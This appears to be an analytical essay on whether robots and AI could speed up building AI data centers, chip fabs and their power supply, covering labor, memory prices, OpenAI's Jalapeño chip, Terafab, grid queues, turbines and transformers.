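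The toolmaker DeWalt has a robot that drills holes in data center floors. In a pilot program, it drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97 percent accuracy and at up to ten times the usual speed, according to company figures in Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction* (2026). If accuracy means holes drilled in the right place, about 27 were misplaced. DeWalt planned to start selling the robot by mid-2026. Floor drilling is a bottleneck in data center construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026), so a faster drill can let later work start sooner.

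All these robots work on flat or open ground and move a tool to known coordinates, and none of them has to handle anything flexible.

### Electrical work, cooling and racks

Electricians make up a large part of the workforce. Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, according to the construction publisher ACPPubs. That is about 30 percent of the 6,000 people on site, though the two counts may come from different months. The electricians' union estimates that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. That budget presumably excludes the computers, and some of the money pays for equipment instead of wages.

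Electrical work includes setting heavy switchgear in place, pulling thick cable through trays and conduits, cutting and stripping the ends, and bolting them to terminals with the right force. Robots do this kind of contact work badly, and a loose connection can overheat and start a fire months later, long after the robot's chance to detect the fault and try again. The law also limits who may do the work. At Abilene, according to Oracle (2026), licensed professionals do all the electrical work that requires a license. A robot would therefore need a licensed electrician to take responsibility for its work, at least at first.

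Pipefitters install the pipes that carry coolant to the racks, then flush and pressure-test them. They already use machines that clamp onto a pipe and carry a welding torch around the joint, but a person has to line up the pipes and set the machine. Machine welding works best in a workshop, where the fitter can turn the pipe or reach it from every side.

Racks usually arrive with most of their computers already inside. Technicians roll them into place and connect the power, coolant hoses and network cables. *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026) reports Nvidia's estimate that the first 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike could run about 1.5 million GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, as in Nvidia's recent designs, that would be about 21,000 racks. If each rack needs 100 connections on site, a robot that gets 99.9 percent of them right would leave about 2,100 faults for people to find.

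Most of the robots now working among the racks are being tested. Meta is trying out robotic arms from several companies for data center maintenance, according to *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers Being Weak Job* (Wilkins, 2026). Hyperscale Data, a much smaller company, planned to make 30 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and put humanoids to work in its Michigan data center, according to *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026). Robots that patrol a building and measure temperatures are further along, because they don't have to touch anything. In server factories, machines have long placed chips on circuit boards, but people do much of the final assembly. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn were discussing using humanoids in Foxconn's new server factory in Houston.

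The last stage is commissioning, in which engineers check that everything works together. They run the cooling and power systems at full load, often with electric heaters in place of the servers, then cut the power to see whether the backup starts. In its forecasts for another of OpenAI's Texas sites, Epoch AI adds six months after construction for commissioning and installation. Robots that build faster would not shorten that period, but AI that can read sensor data and diagnose faults might.

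### The competition for electricians

Texas has about 71,000 electricians. Across the country, about 20,000 leave the trade each year, and one in three electricians is between 50 and 70, according to The Texas Tribune. New electricians need years of apprenticeship. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses, which helps Texas but does not add to the national supply.

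Data centers can outbid other builders for these workers. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical company in Abilene, pays $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centers that pay $35, plus overtime and living expenses. Gene Lantrip, who builds houses in Abilene, said they now take two months longer to finish.

That delay affected the houses, not the data center. Rosendin brought in workers from 37 states for its West Texas projects, and its president, Justin Tinoco, said the work was going three or four times faster than anyone else's. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on computers can afford to pay electricians more, since an idle building costs it far more than the extra wages. The Abilene project therefore supports Collison's objection on Cheeky Pint that labor isn't what delays data centers.

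Labor would become a tighter limit at the speed Altman wants. Rosendin's peak of 1,800 workers comes to 1,200 per gigawatt. If a gigawatt takes two years to build and OpenAI finishes one every week, it will have about 104 gigawatts under construction at any time. Even if the average crew is half the size of the peak crew, those sites would need more than 60,000 electrical workers, nearly as many as there are electricians in Texas. Other companies would be competing for the same people.

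Robots also have an advantage in training. Wristen has started hiring teenagers straight from high school, and he said each group makes costly mistakes for four or five months. Every apprentice has to go through this separately, but once one robot can wire a panel reliably, its owner can copy the software to all the others.

Safety is another reason to use machines. Time (2026) investigated injuries at the Abilene site and quoted Sean Goldhammer of the Workers Defense Project, who said that large sites often break safety standards because their many subcontractors are short of time and money. Goldhammer had not visited a Stargate site, and Oracle says the project has regular outside audits. Robots could take over heavy lifting and work near live equipment, but a driverless 72-ton machine also creates a new danger for anyone on foot.

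### Moving the work into factories

Builders also already reduce labor on site through prefabrication, which means assembling large pieces of a building in a factory and delivering them ready to connect. Rosendin made 60 percent of Abilene's electrical infrastructure this way, in a subsidiary's factory in McKinney, Texas. ACPPubs reports that this greatly reduced the labor needed on site. Even with prefabrication, the site still needed 1,800 electrical workers.

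Workers build a typical electrical module indoors by mounting switchgear, batteries and controls on a steel frame, wiring them together and testing them. The same people can build one module after another, with the parts at hand and no other trades in the way. A truck then delivers the module to the building site, where a crane sets it down and electricians connect the cables at each end.

A factory also removes most of the difficulties that McKinsey describes. Each part arrives in a predictable place for a robot arm bolted to the floor, and engineers can design the parts to suit the arm. Charge Robotics, a startup from MIT, takes the factory to the site with a portable assembly line. The line puts together 40-foot sections of a solar farm, each weighing about 800 pounds, and a robotic vehicle carries them into position, according to MIT News. The company says the system automates all the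 mechanical installation except driving the piles.

Prefabrication leaves less for a humanoid to do on site, and the remaining work is awkward. Someone still has to join modules that don't quite line up and run cables around whatever the other trades have installed. If factories take the repetitive work, a humanoid has to be good at irregular work to be worth buying. OpenAI might do better to have its first robots build data center modules in factories. Altman's plan to start in factories and data centers would allow for that.

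Prefabrication also has limits, because a module has to fit on a truck and its design has to be final before the factory starts. When Nvidia's next racks need more power or a different kind of cooling, finished modules can become obsolete. Electricians on site can adapt to a late change more easily, and in principle a good humanoid robot could too.

### Who builds OpenAI's data centers

OpenAI employs very few of the people who build its data centers. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe hired three main contractors, DPR Construction, Rosendin and Southland Industries. At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only when capacity becomes available.

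OpenAI has some influence over what these companies build. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, which would build a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. The partners also agreed to develop a new way of building data centers that uses OpenAI's design. OpenAI could design the buildings to suit its robots, which may be the most useful thing it can do for them now.

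Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in August 2026, having joined from Meta in March 2025. *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026), from the trade site Compute Forecast, links his departure to a turn toward renting capacity from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI cut its planned spending on compute through 2030 from about $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in February 2026, then raised it to around $750 billion. It had also pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reports that Sachin Katti, a former Intel executive, had already taken over part of the responsibility for the buildout.

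Two months after Malone left, Altman said on Cheeky Pint that OpenAI was learning to build its own data centers. He may have meant design and engineering, which OpenAI does, or managing construction itself in the future. Compute Forecast reports that OpenAI still controls more than half a dozen sites under development, where it could try managing construction.

Leasing makes it harder for OpenAI to benefit from its own robots. If SB Energy used them to build PORTS-Pike more cheaply, SB Energy would keep the savings unless the lease required it to pass them on. SB Energy also has good reason to avoid experiments, because OpenAI pays it no rent until the capacity is ready. It lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and may put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. OpenAI could reduce SB Energy's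 risk by guaranteeing to cover the cost of any delay its robots cause, or by trying them first on a site it builds itself.

Another complication is that OpenAI has promoted PORTS-Pike to people in Ohio partly by promising 35,000 construction jobs. The campus is also covered by a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions. Robots that did half the work would break the jobs promise, which helped to win local support. OpenAI could avoid this if electricians are so scarce that robots only fill jobs nobody is available to take. Altman described the robots' purpose this way in May 2026, when he said they would support skilled workers.

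### SoftBank's robots

SoftBank may send robots to OpenAI's sites before OpenAI does. Quartz (2026) cited an April 2026 Financial Times report that SoftBank was planning a company called Roze, which would use autonomous robots to build data centers. SoftBank hoped to list Roze in the United States at a valuation of about $100 billion, and some executives wanted to do so in the second half of the year. Capacity (2026) reported that SoftBank declined to comment and that Roze had no product or published revenue. The reports are good evidence that SoftBank was considering the idea, but they don't show that it has robots that can do the work.

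In August 2026 SoftBank put $200 million into Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company that equips excavators to drive themselves, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank дала $200 млн на ускорение оснащения экскаваторов автономным ИИ-управлением* (2026). SoftBank has also agreed to buy the robotics division of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.375 billion. ABB mostly makes industrial arms, which would suit module factories better than building sites.

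In November, Chinese regulators prohibited SoftBank's acquisition of ABB's robotics division in China. They were concerned that data from the robots would go abroad and be used to train AI models, according to *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (Wessling, 2026). SoftBank and ABB then reportedly discussed a sale without the Chinese business, which brings in about 30 percent of the division's revenue, according to *ソフトバンクのABBロボット買収「中国禁止」でメディアは騒ぎすぎ* (今泉, 2026). SoftBank would still get the engineers and factories elsewhere, but not the data from ABB's largest market.

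If SoftBank completes the purchase, it will own a maker of robot arms, a stake in self-driving excavators, and a builder with 8.8 gigawatts of data centers under contract or construction. OpenAI plans to show a prototype in 2027, when work on the first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike should be well under way. OpenAI's robots could still help with the later phases, which run until 2032, but SB Energy would be free to choose SoftBank's instead.

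## Chips and memory, the parts that are hardest to make

A data center can't compute anything until it has processors and memory, however quickly OpenAI or SoftBank can put up the building. Altman plans to have robots run chip factories as well, Constantin reported. This is the hardest item on his list, and a slightly odd one, because fabs are already more automated than almost any other kind of factory. Chips are scarce mainly because very few companies have the equipment and expertise to make them, and because a new fab costs billions of dollars years before it earns anything.

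### From a design to a finished processor

Designers describe a chip's circuits in code, and software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The designers then send the final layout to the manufacturer, a step called "tape-out". The manufacturer makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. One machine lays down a thin film, another adds a light-sensitive coating, and a third projects a mask's pattern onto the coating. Chemicals or plasma then remove the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and wash it. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, with more than a thousand steps over about three months.

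The projection step, lithography, requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers of an AI processor. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, the tin gives off the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it to the wafer. A machine costs around $200 million, and the newest kind costs nearly twice that. ASML delivered fewer than 50 a year in 2024 and 2025.

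TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI processors. Samsung and Intel can make comparable chips but have far fewer AI customers. The memory comes from different fabs, and three companies make nearly all of it: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They make high-bandwidth memory by stacking eight or more thin chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and running wires vertically through the stack.

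In the last stage, advanced packaging, a manufacturer (usually TSMC) mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A bad joint can waste a good processor and all the memory around it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Another processor fab would therefore have added few AI chips that year.

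A fab's output also depends on its yield, the share of chips that work. The simplest model is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimeters, and a wafer has room for about 65 of them. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45 percent of the chips work, which is 29 per wafer. Halving the defects raises the yield to 67 percent, or 44 per wafer. The fab would produce half as many chips again without a new building or machine. The real gain is smaller, because manufacturers can switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest, but better yield is still the quickest way to get more out of an existing fab.

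### The work left for people

Humanoid robots would have little to carry in a modern fab because machines already move the wafers. Small vehicles carry them in sealed pods of 25 along rails under the ceiling and lower each pod onto the next machine. A robot arm inside that machine removes the wafers one at a time, and software routes the pod to its next stop afterward. Chipmakers adopted this system when they moved to 300-millimeter wafers around 2000, partly because full pods are heavy and people shed particles that ruin chips.

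As a result, a fab has few workers for its cost. The first phase of Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas would cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026), which is $5.6 million of investment per job. If each worker costs $150,000 a year, payroll is $450 million a year, while the investment, spread over five years, is about $3.4 billion a year. Replacing all these workers with free robots would save about an eighth of the combined total.

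Much of the remaining work is maintenance. Technicians open the machines, scrape out deposits, replace worn parts and tighten bolts evenly enough to hold a vacuum. Robots have started to do some of this. In December 2024 Lam Research, an American maker of etching equipment, introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that a technician brings to a machine to fit parts, tighten bolts and clean the chamber. Dextro has an advantage because it works on Lam's own machines and can store their exact dimensions. This work suits robots much better than cabling a half-finished data center does, though a mistake can stop a machine that costs more than a hundred robots.

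Installing the machines is harder to automate. ASML's newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need roughly six months to assemble it. Pipefitters also have to connect each machine to gas, chemicals and extremely pure water, and a small leak can contaminate wafers or kill someone.

The most valuable work in a fab is finding out why chips fail, which is the engineers' job. AI may help more here than robots could, since much of the work is searching for patterns in measurements from thousands of steps. But any explanation it finds still has to be tested on real wafers. If a wafer takes three months, an engineer who needs the finished chip to judge a change gets only four rounds of experiments a year, however good the analysis. AI could not cut that production time from months to hours, but it could still speed up learning a good deal, because the fab can run many experiments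 at once and some faults show up after a few steps.

### What a new fab costs and how long it takes

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, about three and a half years later. In 2023 it warned of a delay because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. Its planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion in 2025, and the 2025 plan covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center.

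TSMC was faster in Kumamoto, Japan, where crews worked around the clock and the fab went from groundbreaking to volume production in about two years and eight months, for about $8.6 billion. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Kumamoto fab makes older kinds of chip and doesn't need EUV machines, but it suggests that construction robots that can work all night could save months.

Using robots to construct an advanced chip fab would save only a small share of the cost, because equipment accounts for roughly three-quarters of it. In a $20 billion fab, that leaves about $5 billion for the building. If half of that is labor and robots halve the labor bill, the owner saves about $1.25 billion, or 6 percent of the total.

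Some fabs also open late because they lack buyers. In 2021 Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, that was due to start production in 2024. It delayed installing the equipment because it had too few customers, until Tesla placed a $16.5 billion order in July 2025.

### Whether the market is failing

Altman told Collison that the invisible hand was failing because high prices had not brought more memory. The contract price of a common memory chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The research firm Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4 percent. If both figures cover the same twelve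 months, the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

Cloud companies are paying much of this bill. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, takes 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68 percent in 2027. TrendForce expects their total spending to grow by 50 percent in 2027. If these estimates are right, the companies will spend about 9 percent less on everything other than memory that year. That seems extreme and may not happen, but it shows how much of a larger budget could go to more expensive memory.

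But a fab takes longer than a year to build, so a year of high prices with little new output doesn't prove that the market has failed. Memory makers have responded. SK hynix opened a clean room in a new fab in Cheongju in October 2025. A month later Samsung restarted work on a fifth factory in Pyeongtaek, which it planned to start running in 2028, and Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027. Most of this capacity could not have reached customers by the time Altman spoke. It may not be enough, since suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond.

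Altman is right that memory makers have reason to fear a glut. Some have gone bankrupt, and others have run into financial trouble, after the industry built for demand that didn't last. Creditors rescued Hynix, now SK hynix, in 2001. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida did in 2012. In 2023, when demand for phones and computers slumped after the pandemic, SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, about $6 billion.

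Caution is rational if demand may fall before a fab has paid for itself. A company deciding on a fab today needs to know the price of memory in 2030, and nobody can forecast demand that far ahead. Even forecasts for the next quarter can change within two weeks. On 6 November 2026 TrendForce expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in the first quarter of 2027. Twelve days later it forecast an increase of 5 to 10 percent for that quarter, down from 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, and almost none by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

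OpenAI's changing plans have made it hard for memory makers to know how much capacity to build. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix that mentioned up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, a large part of world production. Four months later it cut its planned spending on compute by more than half, then raised it somewhat. Sarah Friar wrote for OpenAI that companies must plan infrastructure years ahead while customer demand changes much faster. Her argument also supports the memory makers, whom Altman criticizes for roughly the same caution she applies to what OpenAI builds.

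A better argument for Altman's view than the one he gave is that three companies sell most of the world's DRAM, and each lowers the price of its own existing output when it expands. Samsung takes 38 percent of DRAM revenue. If it built enough factories to raise world supply by 5 percent, the extra memory would be worth about $10 billion a quarter at third-quarter prices. But if we assume that each 1 percent of extra supply lowers the price by about 2 percent, Samsung would lose most of that on the memory it already sells, and its revenue would rise by only about $2 billion. Economists count this kind of restraint by a few large sellers as a market failure. Samsung can afford to build, since the whole company made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter.

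In another respect the market is working, because memory is going to the buyers who will pay the most for it. In the interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that compute costs AI companies about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Phone and PC makers cannot pay as much for memory as AI companies can, and their shipments have fallen by about 20 percent. Altman said on Cheeky Pint that it was "quite terrible" for so much scarce DRAM to sit in personal computers. After a backlash, he said that people had taken the remark out of context.

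Ordinary DRAM may bring in more revenue per wafer than high-bandwidth memory. According to TechRadar, Counterpoint's research director put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit and the newest high-bandwidth memory at close to $4. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer per bit. At those prices, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in about 50 percent more. Some of that DRAM still serves AI, because AI agents do much of their work on conventional servers, which use ordinary memory.

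Robots would change the memory makers' choice only a little. A fab that costs 6 percent less would still lose a lot of money in a glut. Faster construction would help more, because a company that can open a fab in two years has to forecast demand two years ahead instead of three or four. But neither change gives Samsung a reason to lower its own prices. A newcomer would have a reason to push prices down, and so would a large buyer, which gains when they fall. OpenAI could do so without robots, by promising to buy a fab's output for several years or paying for part of the fab in advance. Two days after the podcast appeared, Altman met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, but neither company has reported a memory deal.

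### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI has gone further with design. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a processor for inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The chip company Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica handles boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

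OpenAI (2026) said that its Jalapeño chip had shown substantially better performance per watt than the best existing chips in early tests, and that samples were already running one of its coding models in the lab. It planned to first deploy the chip at the end of 2026. Microsoft expected to buy 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

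The speed of the design work is the result most relevant to Altman's loop. OpenAI and Broadcom went from the first design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models doing some of the design and optimization. Tom's Hardware noted that a custom chip normally takes a year and a half to two years, and that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier projects. So AI already helps to produce the hardware that runs AI, though nobody outside the companies can tell how many months it saved.

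Even with a finished design, OpenAI needs a factory to make its Jalapeño chip. The chip uses high-bandwidth memory, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*, so OpenAI needs the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia, as well as wafers from the same manufacturer, TSMC. When TSMC's lines are full, each wafer used for Jalapeño leaves one fewer for other customers. OpenAI can still gain by paying Nvidia less and by getting more answers from each wafer and each gigabyte of memory. If Jalapeño were 30 percent better on both measures, OpenAI could serve as many users as it could with 30 percent more of the old chips. A further increase in useful compute would require another better design, while a new fab adds chips every month.

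OpenAI considered building its own fabs but dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI to build its first AI chip with Broadcom and TSMC*. Using robots to run fabs for OpenAI would reverse that decision.

### Musk's Terafab

Musk is trying the approach that OpenAI dropped. In March 2026 he said that Tesla and SpaceX would jointly build a chip factory called Terafab, starting with an advanced fab in Austin. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted that he had no background in chipmaking and a history of overpromising. By August the plan had grown to a 100-million-square-foot complex in Grimes County, Texas, with more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building. It would make and package processors and memory on one site.

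Terafab aims to produce more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of compute a year, about 19 times Altman's gigawatt a week. At Nvidia's estimate for PORTS-Pike of 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts, that would take about 350 million GPUs a year. With two large processor chips in each GPU and 44 good chips per wafer, Terafab would need 16 million wafers annually. If each wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times and a machine averages 120 wafers an hour without stopping, making the processors, without the memory, would take about 300 machines. ASML would need more than six years to deliver that many at its recent rate.

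The first phase is far more ordinary, at $16.8 billion, about what Samsung planned to spend in Taylor. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives an envisioned cost of $119 billion for the expanded project, with test chips in 2027 and a 2028 timeline. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that the project had filed permits in the county by 3 December, as its construction window opened. Volume production would start in the second half of 2029 if construction went as fast as in Kumamoto, or in the middle of 2030 at Arizona's pace. Test chips could come earlier from a smaller fab.

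Terafab has also filed eight applications for property tax breaks with local school districts. According to Hong, the company wrote that without the breaks its return would fall below its required minimum and it would probably build elsewhere. Applicants have an incentive to say this, but if it is true, a chip factory is barely worth building even when prices are at a record and its owner will buy the chips. That supports the memory makers' caution.

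Terafab is still the best test of whether a newcomer can end the shortage. Musk's companies want the chips for their own use, so they have less to fear from low prices than Samsung does. They also make humanoid robots and could try them in their own fab. Experience will be the hardest thing for them to get, because TSMC and the memory makers have spent decades learning to raise yields and have no reason to teach a competitor.

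### Plenty of power, too few chips

China offers some evidence on what happens when a country can easily build and power data centers but can't get enough chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which processors it probably held. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

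Horinger's estimated computing power is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Huawei has about 113,000 processors running at Horinger, each about 0.7 times as powerful as an H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips are about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100. If Colossus 2 uses only those newer chips, it has about four times as many processors as Horinger, each about 3.5 times as powerful, which accounts for the 14-fold difference.

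Horinger seems to have enough space but may lack the chips to fill it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the area, so roughly a quarter of the rack space is empty. The racks could also be empty because customers are slow to arrive, and buildings there take about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. But national figures also suggest a chip shortage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. The gap in usable high-bandwidth memory is even wider, at 73-fold in 2026, though Epoch AI expects it to narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

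Abundant electricity helps Huawei make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 processors, five times as many as a comparable Nvidia system, and delivers almost twice the computation, according to SemiAnalysis. This approach works only if Huawei can make the extra processors. Supply is improving, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with more and newer processors than Horinger has now.

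China's experience is relevant to Altman's plan because China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Its robots, builders and power have not made up for the lack of advanced chipmaking equipment, which export controls stop it from buying. The comparison is limited because OpenAI doesn't face that political barrier. It can order from TSMC and the memory makers and wait its turn, so at an American site the power connection may take longer to get than the chips and memory.

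## Electricity, equipment and permits

Getting electricity to a data center often takes longer than building the data center. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) gives one to three years for construction and five to 15 for the grid works. So Collison's objection that permits and parts, not labor, hold up data centers is a fair description of 2026. Whether Altman's reply answers the objection depends on what causes each delay.

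### The queue for the grid

A developer who wants a gigawatt from the grid applies to the local utility. The utility's engineers simulate the grid with the new load to see which lines would overload and whether the grid would keep running if a power plant suddenly failed. They then list the lines and substations the utility would have to build, and the utility and the developer agree on who pays. A long high-voltage line also needs approval from state regulators and a right of way across many people's land. These requirements probably explain most of the waits of a decade or more.

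The studies are slow partly because many of the requests are for data centers that will never be built. Developers often request power in several places and build in only one. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, carried a record 33.3 gigawatts in August 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). By the end of September, data center developers had requested 293 gigawatts from Oncor, almost nine times as much. At $50 billion per gigawatt, building all of those data centers would cost nearly $15 trillion.

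New power plants have their own queue for grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 8,200 generation and storage projects seeking a connection in the United States, with a combined capacity of 2,061 gigawatts. Developers built only 13 percent of what they proposed between 2000 and 2020.

Texas is trying to separate serious requests for electricity from speculative ones. Oncor put forward 45 gigawatts, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, provisionally classified 24 of them as base load, including 10 that already have power, and the rest as "studied load". Developers keep these classifications only if a December audit finds that they told the truth. If the audit removes many speculative projects, it could shorten the wait for serious ones without new construction.

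A data center can also make itself easier to connect to the grid by using less power when demand peaks, because utilities size their networks for the peak. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI promised to do this and described systems that can stop training runs at short notice. In return, it wanted regulators to connect such data centers sooner.

### Turbines and transformers

Developers can avoid much of the grid queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but these are scarce too. Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). An executive at the third large maker, Mitsubishi Power, told S&P Global that deliveries took five years.

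In late 2025, annual orders for gas turbines reached 110 gigawatts worldwide, but factories could make only 60 to 70, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. If Altman's gigawatt a week ran on gas, it would take at least three-quarters of that capacity.

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and sends the hot gas through rows of blades, which turn a generator. The gas is hot enough to melt the first row of blades, so foundries cast them from nickel alloys with cooling channels inside, often as single crystals. The blades sit on a rotor that suppliers make from huge steel forgings. Few companies can produce either part. In Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, called the blades and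 forgings the main bottlenecks.

Expanding turbine production requires more castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers, according to Utility Dive. Robots could help with some of this, such as finishing castings or building a factory. But a new foundry also has to learn to make blades with few defects and prove that they last, and extra labor doesn't shorten those tests much.

Turbine makers, like memory makers, fear a glut, because their orders collapsed after an American gas-plant boom around 2000. Price doesn't stop data center owners from buying turbines, which should reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027. That is $600 million per gigawatt, or little more than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Makers need confidence that the orders will last. Siemens Energy now thinks high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist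 through 2035*), which makes a new factory easier to justify.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, also take a long time to get. Electricity travels efficiently at high voltage, but a data center has to lower the voltage for its equipment. Workers make a large transformer by stacking thin sheets of special magnetic steel into a core, fitting copper windings around it, drying the assembly and filling its tank with oil.

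In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. By May 2026, some waits had reached four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US maker of the steel used in transformer cores, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that the United States imports about 80 percent of its power transformers and that manufacturers struggle to find workers who can wind the copper.

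Winding transformer coils is a promising job for a robot because the work is done indoors at a fixed station and workers are in short supply. But large transformers often have custom designs, which makes the work harder to automate, and the robot would still need steel and copper. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American transformer supply in 2025 fell 30 percent short of demand, so output would have to rise by 43 percent to close the gap. Siemens Energy plans to expand its own transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. If every supplier did the same and demand did not grow, the shortage would end without humanoid robots.

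The shortage may also be smaller than it appears from the order books. ESS News reported that some developers pay extra to reserve production slots before they have chosen a site, much as they file speculative grid requests. Some brokers told Power Magazine that there was no real shortage and that buyers were searching too narrowly. Brokers may be overstating this, since they profit from finding equipment that others miss, but buyers could check by searching more widely, which would take far less time than building a factory.

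### Permits and water

A large data center usually needs zoning approval, building permits and permission to drain the site or fill wetlands. If it burns gas or keeps big diesel generators, it also needs an air permit. Waits vary by location, but for a major new source of air pollution, federal law gives regulators a year to decide once the application is complete. Projects that need a federal decision, such as a power line across public land, may require a full environmental impact statement. A 2023 law generally allows two years for the statement, and opponents can then sue.

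OpenAI has complained that permits for major projects can take years, and it supports the SPEED Act, a bill to accelerate federal reviews. It is also working with national laboratories on AI that would make federal permitting faster and more accurate. AI could draft an application or find its mistakes in hours, but it could not remove the hearings, comment periods and appeals, which exist to give people time to object.

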